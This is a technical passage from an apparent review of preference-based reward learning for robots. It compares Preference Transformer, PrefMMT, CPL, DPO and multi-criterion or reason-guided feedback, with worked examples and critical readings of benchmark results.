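More recent reward models differ in whether they use history. *Robometer* (2026), a general model that scores robot videos, bases its score for each frame on that frame and earlier ones. *HALO* (2025), a reward model for robot navigation, scores each state-action pair separately and gives extra weight to certain regions of the camera image rather than to certain moments.

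### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested Preference Transformer offline, on standard sets of recordings of simulated robots. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion tasks involve hopping or walking forward, and the arm tasks involve lifting a cube or moving a can to a bin. The researchers themselves compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per set, which took ten minutes or less for most sets and one to two hours for the longest ones. They fitted each reward model to the same comparisons and trained policies with an offline algorithm called *implicit Q-learning*.

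The table shows averages over four sets of recordings per column and eight runs per set. For mazes and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. For the arm, the figures are success rates in percent.

| Reward | AntMaze | Locomotion | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM model | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
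| Task reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The maze result is the most convincing, because Preference Transformer beat the Markovian model on all four sets. Its lead on locomotion comes almost entirely from one set of hopping recordings, on which it scored 84.5 and the Markovian model scored 11.6. On the arm tasks, its average lead of about two points is small compared with the variation between runs.

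The researchers also watched pairs of runs without knowing which reward model had produced them, and more often preferred the ones from Preference Transformer. In a separate online test, they used 300 comparisons to teach Hopper a double backflip, which they could not do with a Markovian reward. This is the clearest case for a reward that uses history, since it has to distinguish the second turn from the first, though the evidence is again a video.

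Kim and colleagues repeated the offline experiments with an error-free scripted teacher, which gives every step equal weight and ignores history. Preference Transformer still averaged 50.0 in the mazes, against 26.3 for the Markovian model, almost the same gap as with human answers. The model was designed for people who weight steps unequally and take history into account, so its advantage may not come from matching how people judge clips. Probably, as Kim and colleagues also suggest, a reward based on history is easier for the robot to learn from. In AntMaze the task reward is zero until the robot is close to the goal, so any reward that gives credit for progress should help.

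The locomotion results fit the human explanation better. The two models were level at about 80 with the program's answers, and the Markovian model fell behind only with human answers. But most of that gap comes from a single set of recordings, so it is weak evidence about how people judge.

When judging clips, the researchers marked down an ant that was heading the wrong way or had flipped over. Spotting these faults doesn't require history either, because a simulator's state normally includes the robot's orientation and speed. A Markovian model could therefore in principle learn to penalise both. Judging by regret would also favour an ant heading the right way, without needing importance weights.

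### PrefMMT's results

Zhao and colleagues reused the same maze and locomotion tasks and Kim and colleagues' human answers, and collected new answers for four arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer. They also tested two reduced versions of PrefMMT, one without attention between the sequences and one without attention within them. Every model learned from 100 comparisons per task, and each result is an average of five runs.

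| Reward | Locomotion | AntMaze | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian model | 69.5 | 17.3 | 63.3 |
| LSTM model | 66.9 | 9.4 | 62.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 83.0 | 41.1 | 62.3 |
| PrefMMT without attention between sequences | 71.3 | 37.8 | 62.5 |
| PrefMMT without attention within sequences | 78.4 | 37.9 | 62.2 |
| PrefMMT | 88.3 | 56.4 | 73.1 |
| Task reward | 76.0 | 48.8 | 62.6 |

PrefMMT had the highest average in all three domains and the highest score on 8 of the 12 tasks. It also beat a version of Contrastive Preference Learning without that method's usual pre-training. The full model did better than both reduced versions on every task, which suggests that both kinds of attention help. However, the reduced versions are smaller networks. The original Preference Transformer had only one causal transformer layer, and Kim and colleagues noted that more layers could improve its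 results. Some of PrefMMT's lead may therefore come from its size rather than from treating states and actions separately.

Because a different group did these runs, they also partly check the Preference Transformer results. In the medium-sized mazes, where both groups used 100 answers, Preference Transformer scored 67.1 and 62.4, close to Kim and colleagues' 70.1 and 65.3. In the large mazes it did less well than in the original study, but it had a tenth as many answers. The LSTM model's scores were less consistent between the two studies. On one set of medium-maze recordings, it scored 62.9 in the original study and 15.4 in the new one.

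On the four tasks where another model scored highest, Zhao and colleagues compared that model's predictions and PrefMMT's with human answers for another 50 pairs of clips that the models had not been trained on. PrefMMT's predictions correlated more closely with those answers on all four tasks. On the window-closing task, then, the Markovian model predicted people's preferences less well but produced a slightly more successful policy. The check is useful because it measures agreement with people directly, but it leaves out the eight tasks on which PrefMMT did best, and it is small. If a model's predictions match people's answers on 40 of 50 pairs, its true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere between 67% and 89%.

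### Better than the task reward?

Policies trained with PrefMMT have higher average scores than policies trained on the task reward in all three domains. This is odd, because the benchmark scores maze and locomotion policies by the task reward, so policies trained on it should be hard to beat. The offline algorithm evidently learns better from some rewards than others, so a higher policy score may not mean that the reward model is closer to the task reward, let alone to what people want.

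The baseline also varies between studies. Using the task reward, the same maze recordings and the same algorithm, Kim and colleagues scored 58.8, while Zhao and colleagues scored 48.8. PrefMMT's score of 56.4 is higher than the second baseline but lower than the first.

On Meta-World, the task reward, the three rival reward models and the two reduced versions of PrefMMT all averaged between 62.2 and 63.3. Reward models with such different designs would be unlikely to produce such similar results if the reward had much effect on the policy. Only the full PrefMMT scored higher, at 73.1.

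### Good behaviour from bad rewards

Some robots learn well offline from rewards that contain no useful information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. They replaced the task reward with zeros, random numbers, or its own negative. On many sets of recordings the policies still did well, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

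Suppose recordings of the coffee arm stop whenever the cup falls and otherwise run for six seconds. A cautious offline algorithm assigns low values to situations outside its recordings. Dropping the cup leads to such a situation, because no recording shows what happens next. The arm therefore learns to hold on to the cup even if every reward is zero. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within recorded situations a *survival instinct*. It leads to good behaviour only if staying within them usually means doing the task well, as it does when failed runs end early.

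The effect was strong for several sets of hopping and walking recordings, in which longer runs had higher scores. It was weaker for the *medium-replay* sets, which contain more varied behaviour, and wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one on those sets. On 15 Meta-World tasks, wrong rewards often did about as well as plain imitation of the recordings, or better. Implicit Q-learning, which both transformer studies used, was more sensitive to wrong rewards than the most cautious algorithms were. Its success rate on Meta-World fell gradually as the reward got further from the true one.

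Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had already run a similar check in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced every reward in a set of recordings with zero or with the set's average reward. The table gives their results for an algorithm that imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The scores are raw returns, so they are comparable only within a row.

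| Recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| Hopping, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 |
| Rolling a ball through a U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Rolling a ball through a medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

A constant reward did slightly better than the true reward in hopping but far worse in the ball mazes. This is because the maze recordings show a ball travelling to many different places, and the robot can't learn which one matters from imitation alone.

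The hopping results matter for Preference Transformer because most of its lead in locomotion came from the medium-replay recordings. With implicit Q-learning, the choice of reward clearly made a difference there, since scores ranged from 11.6 to 84.5. But a constant reward might have beaten the Markovian model too, and neither transformer study reports a run with one, which would have been an easy check.

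Neither group of sceptics tested AntMaze in these experiments. Its recordings resemble those of the ball mazes, and the wide spread of scores between reward models suggests that the reward matters there. The evidence for both transformers is therefore stronger in the mazes than on the other tasks, but the maze results are weak evidence about human judgement because a script supplied the answers.

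Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check, and propose a number to summarise the result:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

$J^*$ is the estimated best possible return, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest return from training on zero, random or negated rewards. If $J^*$ is 100 and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 80, the bias is 5, and much of a good score is due to the recordings. If $J_{\text{worst}}$ is 20, the bias is 1.25, and a good score is stronger evidence that the reward is good.

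Another solution is to ask for several behaviours from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of a cart with a pole attached, moving at random. They then used comparisons of clips to train the cart to balance the pole, spin it clockwise or spin it anticlockwise. In runs of 200 steps, the average number of steps spent on the requested behaviour rose from 23 to 111 for balancing, from 71 to 128 for clockwise spinning, and from 72 to 190 for anticlockwise spinning. A constant reward would lead to the same policy for all three requests, so it can't pass this test.

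### Do the weights show what people noticed?

The importance weights look persuasive in the published examples. In Kim and colleagues' maze clips, the weight jumps when the ant turns towards the goal in one clip and when it flips over in another. The rewards instead rise gradually as the ant approaches the goal. Zhao and colleagues show similar pictures for PrefMMT. In one clip, attention within the sequence of actions rises sharply at step 53, when the ant flips over, and stays high until step 84 while the ant struggles on the ground.

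But these are a few selected clips, and neither group measured what the annotators were attending to. The annotators' answers can't show whether the weights match their attention, because the model's predictions of those answers depend on each weight multiplied by its reward. In the dropped-cup example, the drop had a weight of 0.6 in one fit and 1/3 in the other, yet both fits gave the same predictions. PrefMMT's attention is even harder to interpret, since several more layers of calculation lie between it and the final reward.

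Another reason for caution is that Kim and colleagues' rules for the maze required annotators to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. The weight may therefore jump at a flip because the network learned part of this rule, so the jump doesn't show that people would give flips so much weight without being told to. The annotators were also the model's designers, who expected such moments to matter.

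With only 100 answers, a single mistake can also affect the rewards. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *PEARL* that a reversed label pushes the reward model in the opposite direction on that pair, and they estimate each reward's uncertainty to limit the damage. A network that can find patterns across 100 steps can fit a mistaken answer in many ways, and it could end up giving a large weight to a moment that nobody noticed.

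Researchers could test the weights by asking annotators to mark the moment that decided each choice, or by tracking their eye movements. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already collects something similar, the reasons attached to the preferred clip, and trains its model to predict them. Changing the clips would be a more direct test. If a flip has most of the weight, replacing it with an uneventful stretch should change people's answers, and removing a stretch with little weight should not.

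## Can a robot learn from comparisons without a reward model?

Yes, the computer can use the comparisons to adjust the policy directly, making the actions in preferred clips more probable and those in rejected clips less probable. This can make reinforcement learning unnecessary. In simulation, this method has worked well with thousands of comparisons, but the results with about a hundred human answers are mixed.

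### How the reward drops out

The computer needs a rule for how far to change each probability. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derive one from the regret model, in which people's choices depend on the optimal advantage of each action. Their method, CPL for short, begins by adding a bonus for variety to the robot's goal:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

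Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this goal doesn't always take the best action. It takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q^*(s,b)/\alpha)}$$

With the bonus included, the value of the state is $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b \exp(Q^*(s,b)/\alpha)$. Taking the logarithm of the policy and multiplying by $\alpha$ therefore gives

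$$\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

Suppose a smooth carry is worth 2, a lurch is worth 1, and $\alpha$ is 1. The best policy chooses the smooth carry 73% of the time and the lurch 27% of the time. The state is worth 2.31, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, which are the logarithms of the two probabilities.

The regret model needs only advantages, so we can put scaled log-probabilities in their place. Each clip gets a score $S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$, and if the annotator prefers clip A to clip B, the loss is

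$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp S(A)}{\exp S(A) + \exp S(B)}$$

The reward no longer appears in the loss. Hejna and colleagues prove that minimising this loss recovers the optimal policy if the answers follow the regret model and are unlimited in number. The method also avoids the unknown constant that can leave an arm hovering beside the table forever, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the computer can't raise them all together.

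### Two clips by hand

Suppose the coffee arm makes two choices. It starts smoothly or with a lurch, with a 50% chance of each. Then it has a 40% chance of going around a guest and a 60% chance of swinging past the guest's face. Clip A shows the smooth start and the detour, and clip B shows the lurch and the swing.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and we ignore discounting, $\exp S$ is the product of a clip's probabilities. This product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for B, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

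The annotator picks A. If the computer stores each choice as log-odds and takes a step of size 1, the log-odds of both actions in A rise by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The smooth start now has a probability of 65% and the detour 55%. The predicted chance of A rises to 69%, and the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.37.

Both actions gained the same amount, even though the annotator may have cared only about the guest's face. Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem of dividing credit among the steps of a clip.

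CPL can also go wrong on actions that no clip shows. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a state with three actions, where annotators have compared only the first two and split evenly. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits the answers perfectly, but so does one with 10%, 10% and 80%. If the third action is tipping the cup over, the second policy does that 80% of the time. CPL therefore multiplies the rejected clip's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which makes the loss lower when the compared actions are probable. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

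Rafailov and colleagues introduced a closely related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), for language models in 2023. It measures probabilities relative to a *reference policy*, usually the model before this stage of training. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. With DPO's scaling parameter set to 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first reply is then 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80%. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which every clip is one step long and both clips start in the same state.

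### Keeping the values but not the reward

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, drop the reward network but keep a function that estimates the value of each action. They work out the reward that those values imply:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If an action is worth 5, the next state is worth 6 and the discount factor is 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 5.4 = −0.4. The computer adds up these rewards within each clip, applies the usual summing formula, and adjusts the values to fit the answers. It alternates this with ordinary policy updates, so the method still involves reinforcement learning.

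It also penalises large implied rewards, because otherwise the unknown constant can push the values up without limit. Without the penalty, the score on one set of hopping recordings fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

Hejna and Sadigh tested Inverse Preference Learning on Kim and colleagues' human answers, against an ordinary Markovian reward network trained with the same offline algorithm. The reward network averaged 87.8 on hopping and walking, compared with 79.1 for Inverse Preference Learning. The two were almost level on the arm tasks, at 79.7 and 79.3. Inverse Preference Learning varied less from run to run.

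Much of Preference Transformer's lead in locomotion may have come from a weak baseline. Hejna and Sadigh tuned their own Markovian reward network carefully and trained it on shorter stretches of the clips. It scored 70.2 on the hopping recordings, where Kim and colleagues' version had scored 11.6. Its locomotion average was 87.8, compared with 83.7 for Preference Transformer.

### Two tests of CPL

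Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated arm tasks from Meta-World. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 runs of each, and cut 64-step clips from them. A program then compared the clips by regret, which it estimated using another policy that always succeeded. CPL first trained a policy to imitate all the clips, good and bad, and then used the comparisons.

With 10,000 comparisons per task, CPL beat the other methods on five of the six tasks. The other methods included a learned reward followed by implicit Q-learning, the offline algorithm used in both transformer studies. CPL did even better when the program compared every possible pair among 2,500 clips, about 3.1 million comparisons. When the robot had only camera images, CPL beat the learned reward on four tasks with the full set of pairs, but the two performed about equally on most tasks with 10,000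 comparisons. Training from images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 hours for the learned reward.

This test suits CPL because a program supplied plenty of answers and judged the clips by the same rule that CPL assumes. A person would need about 25,000 comparisons to rank the 2,500 clips, even by sorting them efficiently instead of comparing every pair.

Zhao and colleagues tested CPL under much harsher conditions when they evaluated PrefMMT. They used 100 human comparisons per task and no pretraining:

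| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 71.9 | 28.1 | 37.6 |
| Markovian reward model | 69.5 | 17.3 | 63.3 |
| PrefMMT | 88.3 | 56.4 | 73.1 |

CPL did slightly better than the plain reward model in locomotion and clearly better in the mazes, but it failed badly on the arm tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reward models are more robust when human answers are few and noisy.

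But their test isn't neutral either. They removed the pretraining because they thought it required training on the task reward until the policy succeeded half the time. The original experiments used policies of that quality only to make the recordings, and pretrained CPL by imitating the compared clips. Pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so removing it may not be the main reason for CPL's low scores.

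A more likely reason is that CPL had too little data. Zhao and colleagues describe training it on the preference data alone, and 100 comparisons contain at most 200 clips, whereas the reward models could score every step in the recordings. On Meta-World, where the recordings seem to have mattered more than the reward, learning from only a few of them would be a serious disadvantage.

Hejna and colleagues had dealt with this shortage in their own test on human answers. They first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips the annotator would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs from the recordings. They didn't use pretraining in this test, so the scores offer a rough check:

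| Recordings | CPL in the original study | CPL in Zhao and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium-expert | 109.1 (100 answers) | 66.4 (100 answers) |
| Walking, medium-expert | 109.2 (100 answers) | 93.7 (100 answers) |
| Hopping, medium-replay | 72.4 (500 answers) | 83.6 (100 answers) |
| Walking, medium-replay | 48.3 (500 answers) | 43.7 (100 answers) |

On the medium-expert recordings, CPL scored much higher in the original study than in Zhao and colleagues' tests, with the same number of human answers. The extra labels probably helped, but differences in code and settings may have too, and on one set Zhao and colleagues did better with fewer answers. In the original study, CPL averaged 84.8 on these four sets, against 80.1 for the plain reward model and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. So with human answers, CPL looks competitive when it has help from a learned judge of clips.

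### Which route needs fewer comparisons?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two routes mathematically, with DPO as the direct one. They measure how much reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Leaving out constants and the cost of staying close to the reference policy, the loss is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ with a reward model, and }\ \sqrt{\frac{d_P}{n}}\ \text{ with well-tuned DPO}$$

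Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d_R$ the number of weights in the reward, and $d_P$ the number in the policy. Suppose the reward needs only five weights to describe a good carry (spilling, speed, distance from people and so on), but the policy needs 500 to move seven joints accordingly. Learning the policy directly then requires about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Nika and colleagues expect this gap to matter more in tasks with many steps, where the reward can be much simpler than the policy.

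DPO can also outperform training with a reward model. If the reward model can't express what people want, perhaps because it has no access to earlier steps, some of its error remains however many comparisons people make. DPO's error can keep shrinking, provided the policy can represent the right behaviour. DPO may also do better when comparisons far outnumber the weights and both methods lose a similar amount of performance by staying close to the reference policy.

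The proofs cover rewards that are weighted sums of features and similarly simple policies, so they are only a rough guide to neural networks. Hejna and Sadigh's results are broadly consistent with the proofs, although their method isn't DPO. Across five Meta-World tasks with scripted answers, the reward network averaged 44% success with 500 comparisons, while their method averaged 41%. With 4,000 comparisons, the reward network averaged 60% and their method 63%. These differences are small, and results varied a lot between tasks.

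### Large robot policies

Researchers now apply preference optimisation to *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually start by imitating many demonstrations, which gives DPO a sensible reference policy. *VISTA* (2026) uses preferences about how well the robot follows a track to tie the robot's actions more closely to what the camera shows. *NORA-1.5* (2025) derives preference rewards from a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and from the actions themselves. *RoDiF* (2026) adjusts *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It is designed to tolerate corrupted human answers.

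Getting suitable pairs is harder for a robot than for a chatbot, which can answer the same prompt twice. To repeat a coffee run exactly, someone would have to refill the cup and ask everyone at the table to sit as they did before. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises an earlier method, GRAPE, for needing paired runs under the same conditions, which it calls infeasible in the real world. The paper's own method learns from moments when a person steps in to help the robot. CPL can in principle compare clips with different starting points, as long as annotators allow for a bad start.

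### What a separate reward model adds

A reward model's main advantage is that it can be reused. After training on 100 comparisons, it can score 10,000 recorded carries that nobody has compared, as well as carries recorded next month. The robot can also practise using the model's scores, without asking people for more answers. Hejna and colleagues developed CPL for fixed recordings and left a version that learns from new human feedback for future work.

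A reward model is also easier to inspect. Before training a robot, an engineer can check whether swinging a cup past someone's face gets a higher reward than carrying it smoothly. CPL's log-probabilities also score each action, but that score combines what people want with what works for a particular robot in a particular room. Inspecting a reward model has limits, since its rewards for single steps are often unreliable.

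Learning a reward model adds a second source of error. Mistakes in the reward affect the value estimates, and mistakes in both affect the policy. Hejna and Sadigh found that training the reward network for too few or too many steps led to worse policies, and choosing the right number usually takes extra comparisons. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* uses contrastive preference learning instead, to avoid overoptimistic value estimates.

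A reward model currently looks like the safer choice for a household robot with many recordings and 100 answers from its owner. Training directly on comparisons is more attractive for a large policy that already behaves sensibly and has thousands of comparisons available. The clip predictor in CPL's human test is a useful compromise because it extends a few answers to many recordings without assigning a reward to every step.

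## What do people mean by "better", and what if they disagree?

When an annotator picks one of two clips, "better" may mean faster, safer, tidier or some mixture, and the choice doesn't show which. Researchers have tried asking about each criterion separately, asking for reasons, and treating a person's decision to take over from the robot as a preference. These methods can clarify what one person wants, but when people want different things, a single reward still serves some of them badly.

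### One reward for two people

Suppose Ruth and Tom both compare carries by the coffee arm, and we score each carry for speed and for safety. Ruth's reward is the speed score plus three times the safety score, and Tom's is three times the speed score plus the safety score. The last column shows the single reward that best fits an equal number of answers from each of them, with the fast carry's reward set to zero.

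| Carry | Speed | Safety | Ruth's reward | Tom's reward | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.32 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ruth picks the safe carry over the fast one 88% of the time, and Tom picks it 12% of the time. The single reward predicts 50%, which is wrong for both. Its average loss on this pair is 0.69, no better than guessing, while two separate rewards would reduce it to 0.37. A robot trained on the single reward will choose the middling carry for everyone, although neither Ruth nor Tom likes it best.

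One annotator who thinks about safety in the morning and speed in the afternoon would produce the same answers as Ruth and Tom. A clearer question would help that annotator, but for Ruth and Tom the computer also needs a record of who gave each answer.

### Asking about each criterion

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the question of which run is better overall with several narrower ones. Annotators at Stanford watched two complete runs side by side and said which was better on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or damage. They could also call a tie, which the method ignored. In the fullest version, annotators named the criteria themselves, in their own words.

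The reward model is a vision-language model with an extra layer that outputs a number. It receives the question "What is the score for speed?", with whichever criterion applies, and images from two cameras. At each sampled moment it gives a score based on the images so far, and the scores add up to a total for the run:

$$\hat r(\tau \mid l) = \sum_t g(o_{1:t},\, l)$$

Here $l$ is the wording of the criterion, $o_{1:t}$ are the images up to time $t$, and $g$ is the network's score. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the criteria. Suppose the annotator says run A is faster and run B is safer, and the model scores A and B 1.5 and 0.5 for speed, and 0.2 and 1.2 for safety. It then gives each answer a probability of 73%, for a total loss of 0.63. If the annotator could give only one overall answer and chose B, the model would also learn to reward B's slowness.

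Using a separate network for each criterion would require a fixed list of criteria and would treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as unrelated. A single network pretrained on language can apply what it learns from one wording to similar ones.

The next step is to train a policy. Torne and colleagues could have averaged the scores and used ordinary reinforcement learning, but they kept the scores separate:

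1. The reward model scores every recorded run on a chosen set of criteria.
2. The computer puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each criterion's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If speed averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a run with a score of 7 gets 2.0.
3. It writes these numbers into the robot's instruction, for example "speed: 2.0, smooth: −0.8".
4. A large pretrained robot policy learns to imitate each run's actions when it receives that run's instruction.

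The policy learns from bad runs as well as good ones, because the instruction describes how each run went. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. The robot can then produce new runs for people to compare, and the process repeats.

### What separate criteria achieved

The real-world tests used a Franka robot arm. It had to put a cube in a requested bowl, fold a pair of shorts three times, move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula, and lay a table. People compared between 239 and 325 pairs of runs per task. The results table shows success rates over 20 trials per method and task.

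| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Also imitating the robot's successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, about as many answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

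The reported gain of 38 percentage points (75% versus 37%) covers only the four real tasks, although the paper's abstract applies it to the two simulated ones as well. The cube task also favours the new method, because one overall preference cannot express which bowl the user wants today. Without that task, the gain is 33 points.

The most impressive result was on the toast task, where Freeform Preference Learning succeeded in 70% of trials with 295 pairs, while 1,492 overall preferences led to 10%. Annotators had trouble with overall judgements when, for example, one robot picked up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and the other used the spatula but dropped it. Toast was the only real task on which annotators clearly chose their own criteria. The researchers list the other three as having preset criteria, so those results support asking about several criteria, but not necessarily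 letting annotators choose them.

The same inconsistency affects another finding. Torne and colleagues report that as the robot improved at folding shorts, annotators shifted their attention from whether each fold happened to wrinkles and alignment. The researchers attribute this shift to annotators writing their own criteria, but shorts-folding is on the list of tasks with preset criteria.

In one simulated task, the robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% when using the same number of overall preferences instead. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Another version used the separate criteria but averaged their scores and gave high-scoring runs more weight during imitation. It succeeded only 18% of the time. On this task, putting scores in the policy's input seems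 to have mattered more than having several criteria. These tests didn't involve language, since the simulated policies received the scores as plain numbers and the reward model had one output per criterion.

The other simulated task tested whether the robot could combine behaviours. The recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When the user asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the robot always succeeded and took 35% less time than a policy trained on the same number of overall preferences. It had learned something about speed from the left peg and used it on the right.

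The same policy could place the nut quickly on the left peg when the user changed the requested scores. Policies trained on overall preferences also reached the left peg in 96–97% of trials, presumably because a low requested score led them there, but they were much slower. The advantage of Torne and colleagues' method was therefore in controlling the peg and the speed separately, though they present fast placement on the left peg as something only their method does well.

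Asking more questions about each pair makes better use of the time people spend watching it. For the toast task, people gave about 1,477 answers on 295 pairs, using 41 labels that the researchers grouped into six topics. Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference, so judging a pair on five criteria would still take about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

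With separate scores, the user also has to choose a target for each criterion. The robot may have no recording of a carry that is both extremely fast and extremely safe, and asking for both could lead to unpredictable behaviour. Torne and colleagues leave automatic selection of these targets to future work.

### Asking for a reason

A person can also give one overall answer and explain it. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets annotators type an optional reason, which a large language model converts into a standard form. If someone says that a robot moved slowly and kept away from people, the model records low speed and high distance from people, and marks both as good. A program then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where the speed was lowest and the stretch where the distance was greatest. These stretches are called *highlights*.

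The reward model gets the usual preference loss and two additional terms. One raises the rewards in good highlights, and the other lowers them in bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \alpha_+ \sum_{t \in \text{good}} \lambda^{l_t}\, \hat r_t + \alpha_- \sum_{t \in \text{bad}} \lambda^{l_t}\, \hat r_t$$

Here $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ set the strength of the terms, and $\lambda^{l_t}$ reduces the weight of a step that is $l_t$ steps before the end of its highlight. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite signs, so minimising it would lower the rewards of good highlights. This must be a misprint, since the stated aim is to raise them.

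In the worked example in the second section, a one-sentence reason could have replaced a second comparison. The annotator preferred the clip in which the arm lurched and then held the cup level, so the reward for the lurch rose from 0.20 to 0.58. If the annotator had added "but it jerked at the start", making the lurch a bad highlight with $\alpha_- = 0.5$, the reward for the lurch would have fallen to 0.08, and the reward for the level hold would still have risen by 0.38.

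However, an engineer has to list the measurable features in advance, so a complaint that the robot "seemed nervous" may not match any of them. The program also picks the most extreme stretch for each feature, which may not be the one the annotator meant. And because the highlight terms are simple sums, training can keep reducing the loss by making the rewards larger, so the weights on these terms need careful tuning.

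In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), Peng, Sun and colleagues ask people which example they prefer overall and which of its features they prefer. Someone comparing two ways of carrying a mug could choose the second overall but prefer the speed of the first. The answers about features help separate the reasons for a choice from incidental differences, such as the mug's colour.

### Do the reasons help?

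The ablations in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* test how much the reasons contribute. An annotator compared 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and ticked reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The network turns the measurements at each step into a reward, and it also predicts which reasons the annotator ticked for the preferred drive. The full loss is

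$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

Suppose the annotator ticked "safe clearance" but not "smoothness", and the network gave them probabilities of 70% and 40%. The reason loss is $-\log 0.7 - \log 0.6 = 0.87$, which adds 0.17 to the total. This term changes the rewards only indirectly, through the layer that both outputs share, and it doesn't specify which steps deserve a higher reward. The smoothing term penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next.

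The policies were trained on a hand-written task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three people then compared drives without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Learned reward | Success (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred by viewers (0.1) | Preferred by viewers (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
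| With smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a lot without smoothing, but smoothing alone, which requires nothing extra from the annotator, did at least as well in all four columns. Adding reasons to smoothing raised the success rate in one setting, lowered it in the other, and made no clear difference to the viewers. It slightly increased the distance from obstacles in both settings, which fits the "safe clearance" label. On this evidence, it would be sensible to try smoothing before asking annotators for reasons.

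### When a person takes over

People sometimes show a preference without being asked, by taking control from the robot. If someone seizes the controls as the coffee arm swings towards a guest, they presumably prefer their own movement to the robot's.

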